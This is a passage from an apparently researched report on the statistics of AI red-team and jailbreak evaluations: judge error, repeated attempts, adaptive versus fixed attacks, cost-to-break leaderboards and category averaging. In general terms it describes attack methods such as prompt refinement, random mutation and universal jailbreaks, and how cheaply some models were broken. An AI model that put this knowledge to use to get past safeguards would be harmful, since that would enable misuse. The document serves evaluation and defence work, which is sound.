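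A test in which no attack succeeds is still useful for ruling out common failures. If a model failed 5% of the time, 200 independent attacks would almost certainly reveal it. But to show that the failure rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million attacks without a success. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared eight sets of tests with this kind of requirement and found them large enough for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

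### False winners and tiers

Comparing many models makes chance differences more likely. If 20 models all have a true ASR of 5% and each is tested on its own 400 attacks, luck alone will typically give the best model a score near 3% and the worst a score near 7%. If the tester repeats the test with new attacks, the winner's expected score is still 5%. The top score in a long ranking is therefore usually a little better than that model's true ASR, even when the models do differ.

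Pairwise tests have the same problem. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so even if all the models are equally secure, an average of nine or ten pairs will appear to differ at the 95% level. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, sets a stricter threshold for each pair. In Conley and Chang's single-turn test, 15 models form 105 pairs, so the correction raises the multiplier in the half-width formula from 1.96 to about 3.5. The ASRs of the Claude models ranged from 2.19% to 3.64%, a gap of 1.45 points. This gap exceeds the uncorrected half-width of 1.0 points but not the corrected half-width of 1.9, so it is no longer convincing. GPT-5.2, at 4.74%, is still distinguishable from Claude Opus 4.5 after the correction. Arawjo points out that such corrections can be too strict when the models share test items, and offers software that calculates more suitable intervals and groups tied models into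 bands.

Sometimes the data support only performance tiers, not a full ranking. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, ranked 39 models on tasks for the German public sector. In question answering, the intervals of 15 other models overlapped with the leader's, and only 2 of the 38 pairs of adjacent models had intervals that did not overlap. The researchers advise reading this ranking as a set of tiers and choosing within the top tier on other grounds, such as energy use or transparency. The summarization ranking, by contrast, had a clear winner.

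The size of a tier also depends on the method. Checking whether intervals overlap is a crude test. Two equally wide intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by twice the half-width, while an unpaired comparison is already significant at 1.4 times the half-width. Some of the 16 models in the top tier may therefore be distinguishable. The weighting of the data matters even more. Dalerci and colleagues weighted all datasets equally so that their small, specialised ones would count. When they weighted datasets by size instead, the top tier for question answering shrank from 16 models to 4, but the score was then a weaker measure of performance on the public-sector material for which they had built the benchmark.

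## How much of the score comes from the judge?

A larger test narrows the confidence interval around an attack success rate (ASR), but it doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. If a judge labels one harmless reply in twenty as harmful, it will do so whether the test has 200 attacks or 20,000.

Some judge models are general-purpose language models that receive the harmful request, the target's reply and a written definition of harm, and return a verdict such as "harmful" or "not harmful". Others, like HarmBench's, are classifiers trained specifically to label replies. Testers may also split the decision into steps. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge made of several models, which first looks for a refusal and decodes any disguised text. It then gives the reply 0 to 2 points each for treating the harmful act as acceptable and for offering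 practical help. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale counts as a success for the attacker.

Whether a judge's verdict is correct depends on the definition of harm, and definitions differ. HarmBench counts a buggy keystroke recorder as a success, but a judge told to look for usable information might not.

### False positives and missed harms

When a judge calls a harmless reply harmful, it makes a false positive, which raises the ASR. When it calls a harmful reply harmless, it makes a false negative, which lowers the ASR. A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless replies that it flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the ASR that a tester should expect from such a judge:

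expected ASR = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

False positives matter most for models that resist nearly every attack, because almost all their replies are harmless. Suppose 2% of 1,000 attacks really succeed, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 18 of the 20 harmful replies and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The reported ASR is then 6.7% instead of 2%, and nearly three quarters of the reported successes are false. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) gives a similar result from medicine. If 1% of cases contained a real fault, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct, compared with 63% if 5% of cases did.

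False negatives can be just as damaging. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with the majority vote of three people on the same 596 replies. The ASRs in this table follow from Gao's results:

| Judge | Harmful replies flagged | Resulting ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | 45% |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 36% |
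| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 3% |

The three general-purpose judges were small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so a large current model would probably do better. The classifier also had an advantage because its developers had assembled these replies to validate it. Still, a publisher who used the last judge would have reported an ASR of 3%, even though people considered almost half of the replies harmful.

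### Twelve wordings of the same instructions

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) kept the judge model the same and changed only its instructions. Zhang sent HarmBench's 400 requests to six models at temperature zero and saved one reply to each request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every reply under 12 different prompts.

All 12 prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. Half told the judge to assess the reply claim by claim, and the other half as a whole. In each half, three prompts gave the judge the role of an experienced safety expert and three gave it no role. Zhang varied only the wording among the three prompts for each combination.

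| Target model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Range in points | Largest range from wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The share of DeepSeek V3's replies judged harmful nearly tripled when the judging changed, although the replies were the same. For comparison, the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 25% on 400 requests extends about 4 percentage points either side.

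The wording of the judge's system prompt mattered more than the method of assessment or the judge's role. Two of the prompts gave nearly the same instruction in different words. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate was 21.1% with "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition" and 35.1% with "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level".

The ranking of the models changed much less than their scores. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all 12 prompts, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for the lowest. On average, switching from one prompt to another changed the order of roughly one of the 15 pairs of models.

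The disagreements mostly involved models in the middle of the ranking. To test how stable the ranking was, Zhang drew 1,000 random resamples of the requests and counted how often two models changed places between at least two prompts. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 83.6% of resamples, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 67.9%, and GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 in 55.8%. These percentages overstate the disagreement, because a resample counts as a reversal even if only one of the 12 prompts gives a different order. On the original 400 requests, GLM-5 looked less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under nine prompts, safer under two and equally safe under one.

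DeepSeek V3's position at the unsafe end of the ranking is stable, with reversals in at most 1% of resamples. The safest position is much less certain, because MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1 changed places in 51.5% of resamples, although Zhang describes it as equally stable.

Most of the variation came from copyright requests, whose harmful rate moved by 39.6 points between prompts, compared with 5.4 for misinformation, 4.3 for chemical and biological harm, 3.5 for cybercrime and 0 for harassment. Copyright makes up a quarter of the requests, so it could account for almost 10 of the roughly 12 points by which the six models' average rate moved. The definition of harm may partly explain this, since it's hard to say whether a paraphrased song lyric is "actionable information". HarmBench's own rule avoids the problem by requiring the protected text itself. The zero for harassment doesn't show that the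 judge is reliable, because no harassment reply received a harmful verdict under any prompt.

Zhang's experiment shows that results differ between prompts, but without human labels it can't show which prompt is right. DeepSeek V3's true rate could be close to 13%, close to 38%, or outside that range. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the judge and one of the targets, so it may have scored its own replies differently.

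In a second experiment, Zhang used three judge models, and the rankings agreed less. However, the strictest judge, GLM-5, received only wordings that had also tended to produce high rates with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the judge model from that of the wording.

### An audit with human labels

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected the human labels that Zhang's experiment lacked. They used 100 HarmBench requests to attack four open models with five methods, one of which sent the request unchanged. People rated the replies from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance, and the researchers counted replies rated 3 or higher as harmful. They compared these labels with the verdicts of four widely used judges.

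For the main comparison, the researchers selected equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, so guessing would be right half the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better. Their accuracy depended on the attack and the target model. When the attacker sent plain requests, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

The same classifier agreed with people on 90% of the replies in Gao's comparison. Much of the difference probably comes from how the replies were selected. Schwinn and colleagues first ran every reply through a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, and asked people to label only the replies it flagged. This saved money because most attacks end in an obvious refusal, but it also removed the easy cases, so accuracy over a whole test would be much higher than in this audit. The ASR may still be badly wrong, since it depends mainly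 on the doubtful replies that remain.

No person reviewed the replies that StrongREJECT cleared, so the audit can't show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed or how the other judges would have done on them.

The preprint contains two numerical errors. It gives the total number of labels as 6,642 in some places and 6,442 in another. The correct total is 6,642, because the researchers labelled 2,370 replies and outside workers labelled 4,272. The preprint also gives the share of harmful replies as 78%, but it counts 1,437 harmful replies and 5,205 harmless ones. The two percentages are swapped, and 22% of the replies were harmful.

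People considered almost four in five of StrongREJECT's positive verdicts wrong. In one comparison, the attack with the highest success rate had the lowest after correcting for such errors. That attack makes many attempts, and each one is another chance for a false positive.

Using several judges may not help much, because a panel can outvote one judge's mistake only if the other judges don't share it. Schwinn and colleagues found that judges often all agreed on a wrong verdict. In the clinical study, six judges combined were better than the best single judge at telling faulty cases from sound ones, but only slightly, scoring about 0.85 compared with 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

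### Correcting the score

A tester who knows a judge's error rates can work backwards from the observed ASR to the true one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

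If the observed ASR is 10% and the judge has a 5% false positive rate and 90% sensitivity, the true ASR is (10 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 5.9%. Of 1,000 attacks, about 59 succeed, and the judge flags 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 941 harmless replies, which brings the total to 100.

The tester has to estimate both error rates from replies that people have labelled, and a small sample isn't enough. If the 5% comes from five false positives among 100 harmless replies, the 95% Wilson interval for the false positive rate runs from about 2% to 11%. The corrected ASR is 9% at the low end of that interval and negative at the high end, which is impossible.

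This happened with the MLCommons benchmark. On 859 replies with human labels, its judge flagged 37.9% of the harmless replies and missed 16.4% of the harmful ones. In the benchmark, the judge flagged only 18.65% of replies to jailbreaks, so the formula gives a true rate of about −42%. The observed rate could hardly have been so low if the judge had also flagged 37.9% of the harmless replies in the benchmark. The error rates from the labelled sample therefore don't apply to the benchmark, perhaps because the sample contained more replies that were hard to judge. Maple and colleagues warn against treating their unsafe-response rates as precise.

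Gao and Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction, which multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. This removes false positives but doesn't add back the harms that the judge missed. Precision also depends on how many replies are harmful, so a figure from one test can't be applied to a much safer model. HarmBench's classifier had a precision of 83.5% on Gao's data, where 45% of replies were harmful. With the same error rates and a true ASR of 2%, the measured ASR would be about 18%. Multiplying by 83.5% would reduce this only to 15%, because the precision would have fallen to about 11%.

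### When the judge's errors differ between models

When a buyer compares two models, the judge's errors cancel out only if the judge makes each kind of error at the same rate for both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's replies, yet the reported ASRs are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge recognises 76% of successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of failed attacks as successes. For the second system, the rates are 90% and 30%.

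Correcting both scores with the first system's error rates makes the comparison worse. The first score becomes 50%, which is right, but the second becomes 73%, so a false gap of 14 points grows to 23. The formula divides by sensitivity minus the false positive rate, so it enlarges any error left in the numerator, and does so most when the judge is poor.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real data, though on a knowledge test rather than a security test. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same judge error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimated difference close to zero, but the interval then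 ran from −64 to +53 points. A different method, which starts from the human labels for each model, worked better but overstated Gemma's lead.

Security tests show similar differences between targets. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a test of multi-turn jailbreaks, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had the highest ASR of five models (83%) when Llama Guard was the judge, and the lowest (27%) when GPT-4o-mini was. Human checks suggest that the high figure was closer to the truth. People agreed with Llama Guard on 77% of this model's replies and with GPT-4o-mini on only 13%, mostly because GPT-4o-mini had missed harmful replies. But Llama Guard's false positive rate also varied, from 0% for one target to 60% for the DeepSeek model. The 60% is a rough figure, because few of the DeepSeek replies that people checked were harmless.

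*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) randomly changed its judge's verdicts in 1,000 simulations, at rates based on how often the judge had disagreed with people, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Random mistakes tend to affect all models alike and average out over many replies, but the simulations don't rule out a systematic bias, such as a judge that repeatedly misreads one model's style of refusal. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report of such a bias, in which two different judges often mistook Claude 2.1's safe replies for harmful ones.

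### Human checks and ranges

The most direct remedy is for people to check a sample of verdicts for each target model, including both replies the judge flagged and replies it cleared. For a model with a low ASR, people can check every flagged reply. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had 44 successful attacks in Conley and Chang's single-turn test.

Harmful replies that the judge missed take more work to find. In the same test, the judge counted 1,962 replies as safe. If people read 300 of them at random and found nothing harmful, up to 1% of the safe replies could still plausibly be harmful. That would be about 20 more successful attacks, enough to raise the ASR from 2.2% to 3.2%.

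A buyer with a fixed limit can adjust the limit instead of the score. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this by using the buyer's limit as the true rate in the formula for expected ASR at the start of this section. If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, a 5% limit on real failures becomes a 9.25% limit on failures counted by the judge. A buyer who applied the 5% limit directly to the judge's figure would, about half the time, reject even a model that never failed, because its expected score would be 5%. As with the correction, the judge's error rates have to be measured on the model under test.

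Publishers can also run several judge prompts and report the range, as Zhang suggests. A score of "13% to 38%, depending on the judge's instructions" is less convenient than a single number, but a buyer is less likely to read too much into it. The range covers only the prompts the tester tried, and the true rate may be outside it.

The result for each prompt is worth publishing too, because ranges alone can hide a consistent difference between models. GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Kimi K2.5 under all 12 prompts, even though their ranges in Zhang's table overlap considerably.

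### Attacks whose success a program can verify

A program can check the outcome of some attacks without interpreting the model's reply. If the attacker wants the model to send a confidential file to an outside address, the tester can check whether it was sent. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, programs inspect the model's tool calls and the e-mails it sent. When success depends on the meaning of a text, a language model answers one narrow yes-or-no question about that text alone. It answers three times, and the majority answer counts.

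Checks that record what a model does can have very few false positives. *Silent Egress* (2026) recorded whether a model contacted an attacker's server after reading a web page. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, it never did. By the 3/n rule, the false positive rate is therefore unlikely to be above 2.5%.

A program's score can still be misleading if the attack never reaches the model. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) first tested 21 models ten times each and found no data leaks. But the document collection that the models were supposed to search was empty, so none of them had seen the hostile instructions. When the test was repeated with the documents in place, three Gemini models leaked data in one, five and ten of their ten runs.

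Testers can record each step of an attack to distinguish a model that resisted it from one that was never exposed to it. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) placed a unique marker in the hostile material and used a program to track it through four stages in 764 runs. The first stage shows whether the model was exposed to the marker, and the last shows whether the attack was carried out. A zero at the last stage is evidence of resistance only if the model was exposed to the marker.

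Program checks also catch only what their developers anticipated. A check for one file name will miss a model that copies the file's contents into an e-mail. A program can confirm that a payment went through or that a record left the database, which covers much of what a buyer fears from prompt injection. But it usually can't determine whether an essay would really help a criminal, so most jailbreak scores will continue to depend on a judge.

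## Why do two tests give the same model different scores?

The security company F5 publishes a monthly index of how well models resist attack, where a higher score means a safer model. In July 2026, F5 Labs (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25, the lowest among the latest flagship models. In August, it gave the same model 70.28. The attacks, the test settings or the hosted model may have changed in between. A buyer who saw only the July score would have viewed Grok 4.3 very differently from one who saw only the August score.

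Two testers can measure different things and both call the result an attack success rate (ASR), so the same model can get different scores even if the judge never makes a mistake.

### What an ASR estimates

The probability that an ASR estimates depends on the threat model. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a threat model must specify the attacker's goals, access and effort, and what counts as success. The tester also needs a rule for counting repeated attempts at the same goal. If a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 goals, and exactly one attempt works for each goal, the ASR is 10% if the tester counts attempts and 100% if the tester counts goals.

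Two attack success rates (ASRs) are a sound basis for comparing models if they measure comparable probabilities and measure them accurately. In practice, the first condition requires both tests to use the same threat model and counting rule. The second depends on the judge and the choice of prompts.

Published tests often differ in their prompts. Beyer and colleagues found tests that used as few as 40 prompts, often with little or no explanation of how the researchers had picked them from a larger set. Prompts labelled "harmful" may also be less harmful than the label implies. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined 160 such prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of jailbreaks. The models in it answered between 31% and 52% of these prompts without any jailbreak, but not all of the prompts were clearly harmful. One only asks how creators of adult content manage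 their online presence. Of ten prompts about political activities, one clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy prohibited, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. The same models would probably have much lower attack success rates on a set of clearly harmful requests.

### One attempt or 392

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of a mismatched counting rule comes from a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who compared two attack methods on the open model Llama 2 13B. One method had an ASR of 89% and the other 31%. For the first, the researchers collected eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per harmful request, and kept the one that a scoring model rated most harmful. For the second, they used a program to improve the prompt over 500 steps, then collected only one reply.

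To see how much the extra replies matter, suppose that each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and in every other case at least one succeeds:

chance of success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A request that has a 1% chance of working on a single try has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so it will almost always count as a success. The gap between 89% and 31% may come from a better method, more tries or both. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give the second method 392 tries, using prompts from its intermediate steps.

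They then ran their own experiment with Llama 2 models and 100 harmful requests, collecting 49 replies to each request under each of 49 settings. The judge called about 20% of single replies harmful under almost all settings, but the share of requests with at least one harmful reply in 49 rose with the temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to produce a harmful reply on any one try, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the single-try average. But a request with even a 2% chance per try has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful reply in 49 tries.

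Repeated attempts may also explain much of the success of more elaborate jailbreaks. In the comparison by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 methods had an ASR of 88% against Llama 2 7B with about 50 attempts per request, and most of the others were below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model the plain requests, without any jailbreak, and collected 50 replies to each. This gave an ASR of 83%, compared with 31% for one reply in the original study. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, and many of the 160 requests were fairly harmless. Still, a publisher who reports a jailbreak's ASR after 50 attempts should also report the ASR from sending each plain request 50 times.

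### Three models that all score 2%

An ASR from one attempt per prompt is an average, and very different models can have the same average. In this invented example, three models each face 100 prompts. Model A fails on every prompt 2% of the time. Model B always fails on two of the prompts and never on the rest. Model C always fails on one prompt, fails 10% of the time on ten others, and never fails on the remaining 89. If attempts are independent, the expected ASRs are:

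| Attempts per prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% | 8% |
| 100 | 87% | 2% | 11% |

A and B are the two extremes. Any model with an average failure rate of 2% on single attempts will have an ASR between 2% and 87% after 100 independent attempts. A tester who tries each prompt once can't tell where in that range a model falls.

The ranking can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. A fourth model that always fails on 4% of prompts has twice A's ASR after one attempt. But A's ASR is higher from the third attempt on, and after 100 attempts it is more than 20 times the fourth model's. A and B also call for different responses. A provider can make A much safer in practice by suspending accounts that keep sending harmful requests. Suspensions would do little for B, because the prompts that succeed against it work the first time, but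 B's developer has only a few weaknesses to fix.

Real models seem to be closer to C. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports an experiment with up to 100 attempts per harmful request. Some requests succeeded on nearly every try, a long tail succeeded rarely, and a large share never succeeded. This makes it hard to predict the effect of many attempts from a few. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes fitting a smooth curve, the beta distribution, to the requests' success probabilities and using it to estimate the ASR for a larger number of attempts. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, a single beta distribution couldn't describe both the requests that nearly always worked and those that rarely did, and the researchers had to add a separate group for requests that never work. A tester with only a few attempts per request would have trouble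 telling that group from the requests that rarely work.

Attempts are not always independent either. If a model gives nearly the same answer each time, as many do at temperature zero, repeating a prompt rarely helps, so the attacker has to change it. Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, a model that never gives a harmful reply will have an ASR of about 63% after 100 attempts per goal.

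A buyer therefore needs to know how many attempts are behind each score. Gray Swan, for example, labels some of its results as the chance of a break in one attempt, so readers can tell that those results don't cover an attacker who keeps trying.

### The method of attack

Fixing the number of attempts makes scores easier to compare, but they still depend on the attack method. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 published methods on the same 200 harmful requests with the same judge. It allowed most methods up to 100 messages to the target model per request. It counted messages because every attacker has to send them and providers limit and monitor them.

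The number of messages a tester allows can change which attack method appears stronger. Within five messages, a method that uses a second model to refine the attack succeeded on 60.5% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 43.5% for a method that makes random changes to the prompt. Within 100 messages, the random method did slightly better, succeeding on 96.0% of requests compared with 91.5%.

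The choice of method can also reverse the ranking of target models. The table shows the ASR after up to 100 messages for GPT-4o and for the more resistant of two open gpt-oss models from OpenAI:

| Attack method | GPT-4o | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes to the prompt | 54.5% | 71.0% |
| Refinement by a second model | 85.0% | 22.5% |

GPT-4o looks safer under attacks that use random changes and much less safe under attacks that use refinement. The attack success rate against the same gpt-oss model ranged from 0% to 97% across all the methods. These models are old, so the figures are little help in choosing one today, but they show how much a score can depend on the publisher's choice of attack.

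Scores also depend on the attacker's access to the model. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) compared the small open model Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. The extra training reduced the ASR from 98% to 75% when an attacker model refined the prompts over ten steps, but raised it from 36% to 67% when a program searched for effective prompts using the target's internal calculations. That kind of search requires a copy of the model. An attacker who only rents access has to develop the attacks on another model, and such transferred attacks succeeded on only 15% of requests against the related model Qwen3-8B. Whether the extra training improved security therefore depends on whether attackers can download the model.

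### Fixed lists and adaptive attacks

Many benchmarks send every model the same list of attacks. A developer can train a model to refuse the attacks on a public list, or block them with a filter, without making the model much safer against new ones. An adaptive attacker can look for weaknesses that the list doesn't cover.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks designed to get around them. Most of the defences had attack success rates (ASRs) near zero in their developers' own tests, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute such near-zero results to fixed lists of attacks and to weak automated attacks that testers hadn't adapted to the defence. The new attacks came from specialists who studied each defence, so the 90% figure is weak evidence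 of how often a casual user would succeed. But a buyer who expects determined attackers shouldn't rely on a near-zero ASR from a fixed list.

An adaptive test's score depends on the attacker's skill as well as the target's resistance, and a mistake by the tester can make a model look secure. Beyer and colleagues found that one formatting error, invisible in the model's text, reduced an automated attack's success rate by 28%. Adaptive attackers also send different prompts to different models, so a buyer cannot compare two models attack by attack.

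Adaptive attacks are not always stronger than fixed ones. In the tests by He and colleagues, one set of eight fixed templates had an average attack success rate of 90.7% across five models. Only one of the seven methods that used an attacker model did better, even with up to 100 messages per request.

A fixed list of attacks is still the best tool for the release checks that Conley and Chang recommend, because the attacks stay the same while the model changes. A fixed list also makes it easy to compare many models, or one model under different conditions. For example, the industry group MLCommons has a jailbreak benchmark that, according to *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, measures a system's safety on ordinary harmful requests and then under attack, with the same criteria. The difference between the two results shows how much the attacks reduce the system's safety.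 A model that does badly on a fixed list will probably do badly against adaptive attackers too.

### The cost of breaking a model

A model that complies on the first attempt and one that complies only on the tenth both have an attack success rate of 100% after ten attempts. Ehghaghi and colleagues use this example to argue that testers should measure the effort an attack takes, which security engineers call the work factor. They measure it by counting computing operations. A template-based attack eventually succeeded on 99% of requests against the smallest version of Qwen2.5 and 94% against a larger version, but reaching a 50% success rate took 2.8 times as much computation against the larger one. Part of that difference arises because a larger model needs more computation for every reply, including refusals.

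FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) expresses the effort in dollars instead. The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and reworded many of them because providers tend to block the exact wording of well-known attacks. They combined the techniques into 1,000 random attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500. The attacks sought help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

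The researchers first tried each attack on eight requests in each of these five domains. If it worked on at least half the requests in a domain, they tried it on 24 more, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72. They call an attack that worked on at least 75% of the full set a universal jailbreak. This threshold is demanding because it requires an attack that someone could reuse for many purposes, not just one lucky reply.

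| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The average cost is what FAR.AI spent on the random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For the two models where it found none, the figure is a lower limit, based on the same reasoning as the 3/n rule for tests with no successes.

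FAR.AI says it tested the four models under identical conditions, which is nearly true. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks before the others and with a lower limit on the length of replies. It also let Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reason less in the first round than in later ones. But the length limit may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of replies, and less reasoning generally makes a model easier to break. Neither difference could plausibly explain a gap from zero to 63.

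The dollar figures give a buyer a sense of scale that an ASR lacks. Almost any attacker can afford $58, while $14,000 would deter many casual ones. But the amounts depend heavily on the assumed attacker. For cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, the average cost was $24. Timm and colleagues also estimated that finding a single universal jailbreak and confirming that it was reliable would cost $206 for an attacker who first screened each candidate on eight requests, and $954 for one who ran the full check on every candidate. Cyberattacks were Grok 4.5's weakest domain by average cost, but its second strongest by the other two estimates. The order of the models, though, stayed the same under every set of assumptions the researchers tried.

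The costs also leave out the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit, and they include the provider's charge for each message. If a provider halved its prices, its model would appear half as expensive to break, even if its safeguards stayed the same. The number of universal jailbreaks per 1,000 attacks doesn't change with the provider's prices, so a buyer should look at both measures.

A single cost per model can hide differences between domains. The random attacks produced no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, so Grok 4.5 has the same lower limit on cost there as Claude Fable 5. FAR.AI reports in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, that $58 was enough to extract harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. But even the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 didn't meet the 75% standard in biology.

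The $14,000 limit also applies only to fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them against every model and request would have cost too much. They note that adaptive attacks can work especially well against the most secure models, where fixed attacks tend to stall. An attacker who adapts might therefore be able to break Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for less money.

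All these figures can become outdated within months. In FAR.AI's tests, expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5, which did as badly or worse in the other four domains. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours in six months, although the institute still broke every system. By November 2026, Gray Swan had results for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, which are newer than any model in FAR.AI's July comparison. Costs can also fall suddenly when someone publishes a universal jailbreak, because other attackers can then use it without paying to find it, until the developer blocks it.

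## What is lost when attack categories are averaged?

Suppose a tester runs the same number of attacks in each of four attack categories against two invented models:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 2% | 2% | 30% | 9% |
| Model B | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Both models have an average attack success rate (ASR) of 9%, so a leaderboard that published only the average would show a tie. Model A's low rates in the first three categories offset its high rate in the fourth. Statisticians call this kind of offsetting within a composite score "compensation".

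### An attacker can choose the weak category

The average would describe the danger correctly if attackers picked a category at random, but few have any reason to do so. This table gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds, assuming that attempts are independent:

| What the attacker does | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Makes one attempt in a random category | 9% | 9% |
| Makes one attempt in each category | 34% | 31% |
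| Makes four attempts in category 4 | 76% | 31% |
| Makes four attempts in category 1 | 8% | 31% |

An attacker who knows nothing about the models does about equally well against both, but one who has learned that category 4 works on model A, perhaps from a few earlier tries, more than doubles the chance of success. As the last row shows, model A is much safer if category 4 consists of attacks that can't reach the buyer's system, such as hostile images sent to a system that accepts only text.

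An average is easiest to interpret when its weights match what the system will receive. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) recommends that tests of software that reads invoices and bank statements weight each type of document by its share of the real workload. But attacks in category 4 will become more common once attackers notice that they work, whereas invoices don't become more common when the software reads them badly.

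For this reason, *Position* (2024) suggests that security tests may be more realistic if they measure the worst case over several attacks instead of the average. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten image classifiers that looked robust against one standard type of attack. Their average robustness across several types was 12.3 percentage points lower, but their worst-case robustness was 23.5 points lower.

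Even the ASR of the worst category can understate how often an attacker would succeed, because an attacker can use a different method for each goal. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) gives an example with two test items, where one attack works only on the first and another only on the second. Each attack has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 100% of the items. If the four categories in the invented example were four methods tried on the same 100 goals, at least one method would succeed on 30 to 36 goals against model A and on 9 to 36 against model B, depending on how much the successes overlapped.

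Real models can have equal averages and very different worst cases. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, scored 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. They changed each item in four ways, for instance by rewording it, and also placed it in a realistic work scenario. Their average score covers all these versions. Their worst-case score takes the lowest result for each item and then averages those. Higher scores are safer:

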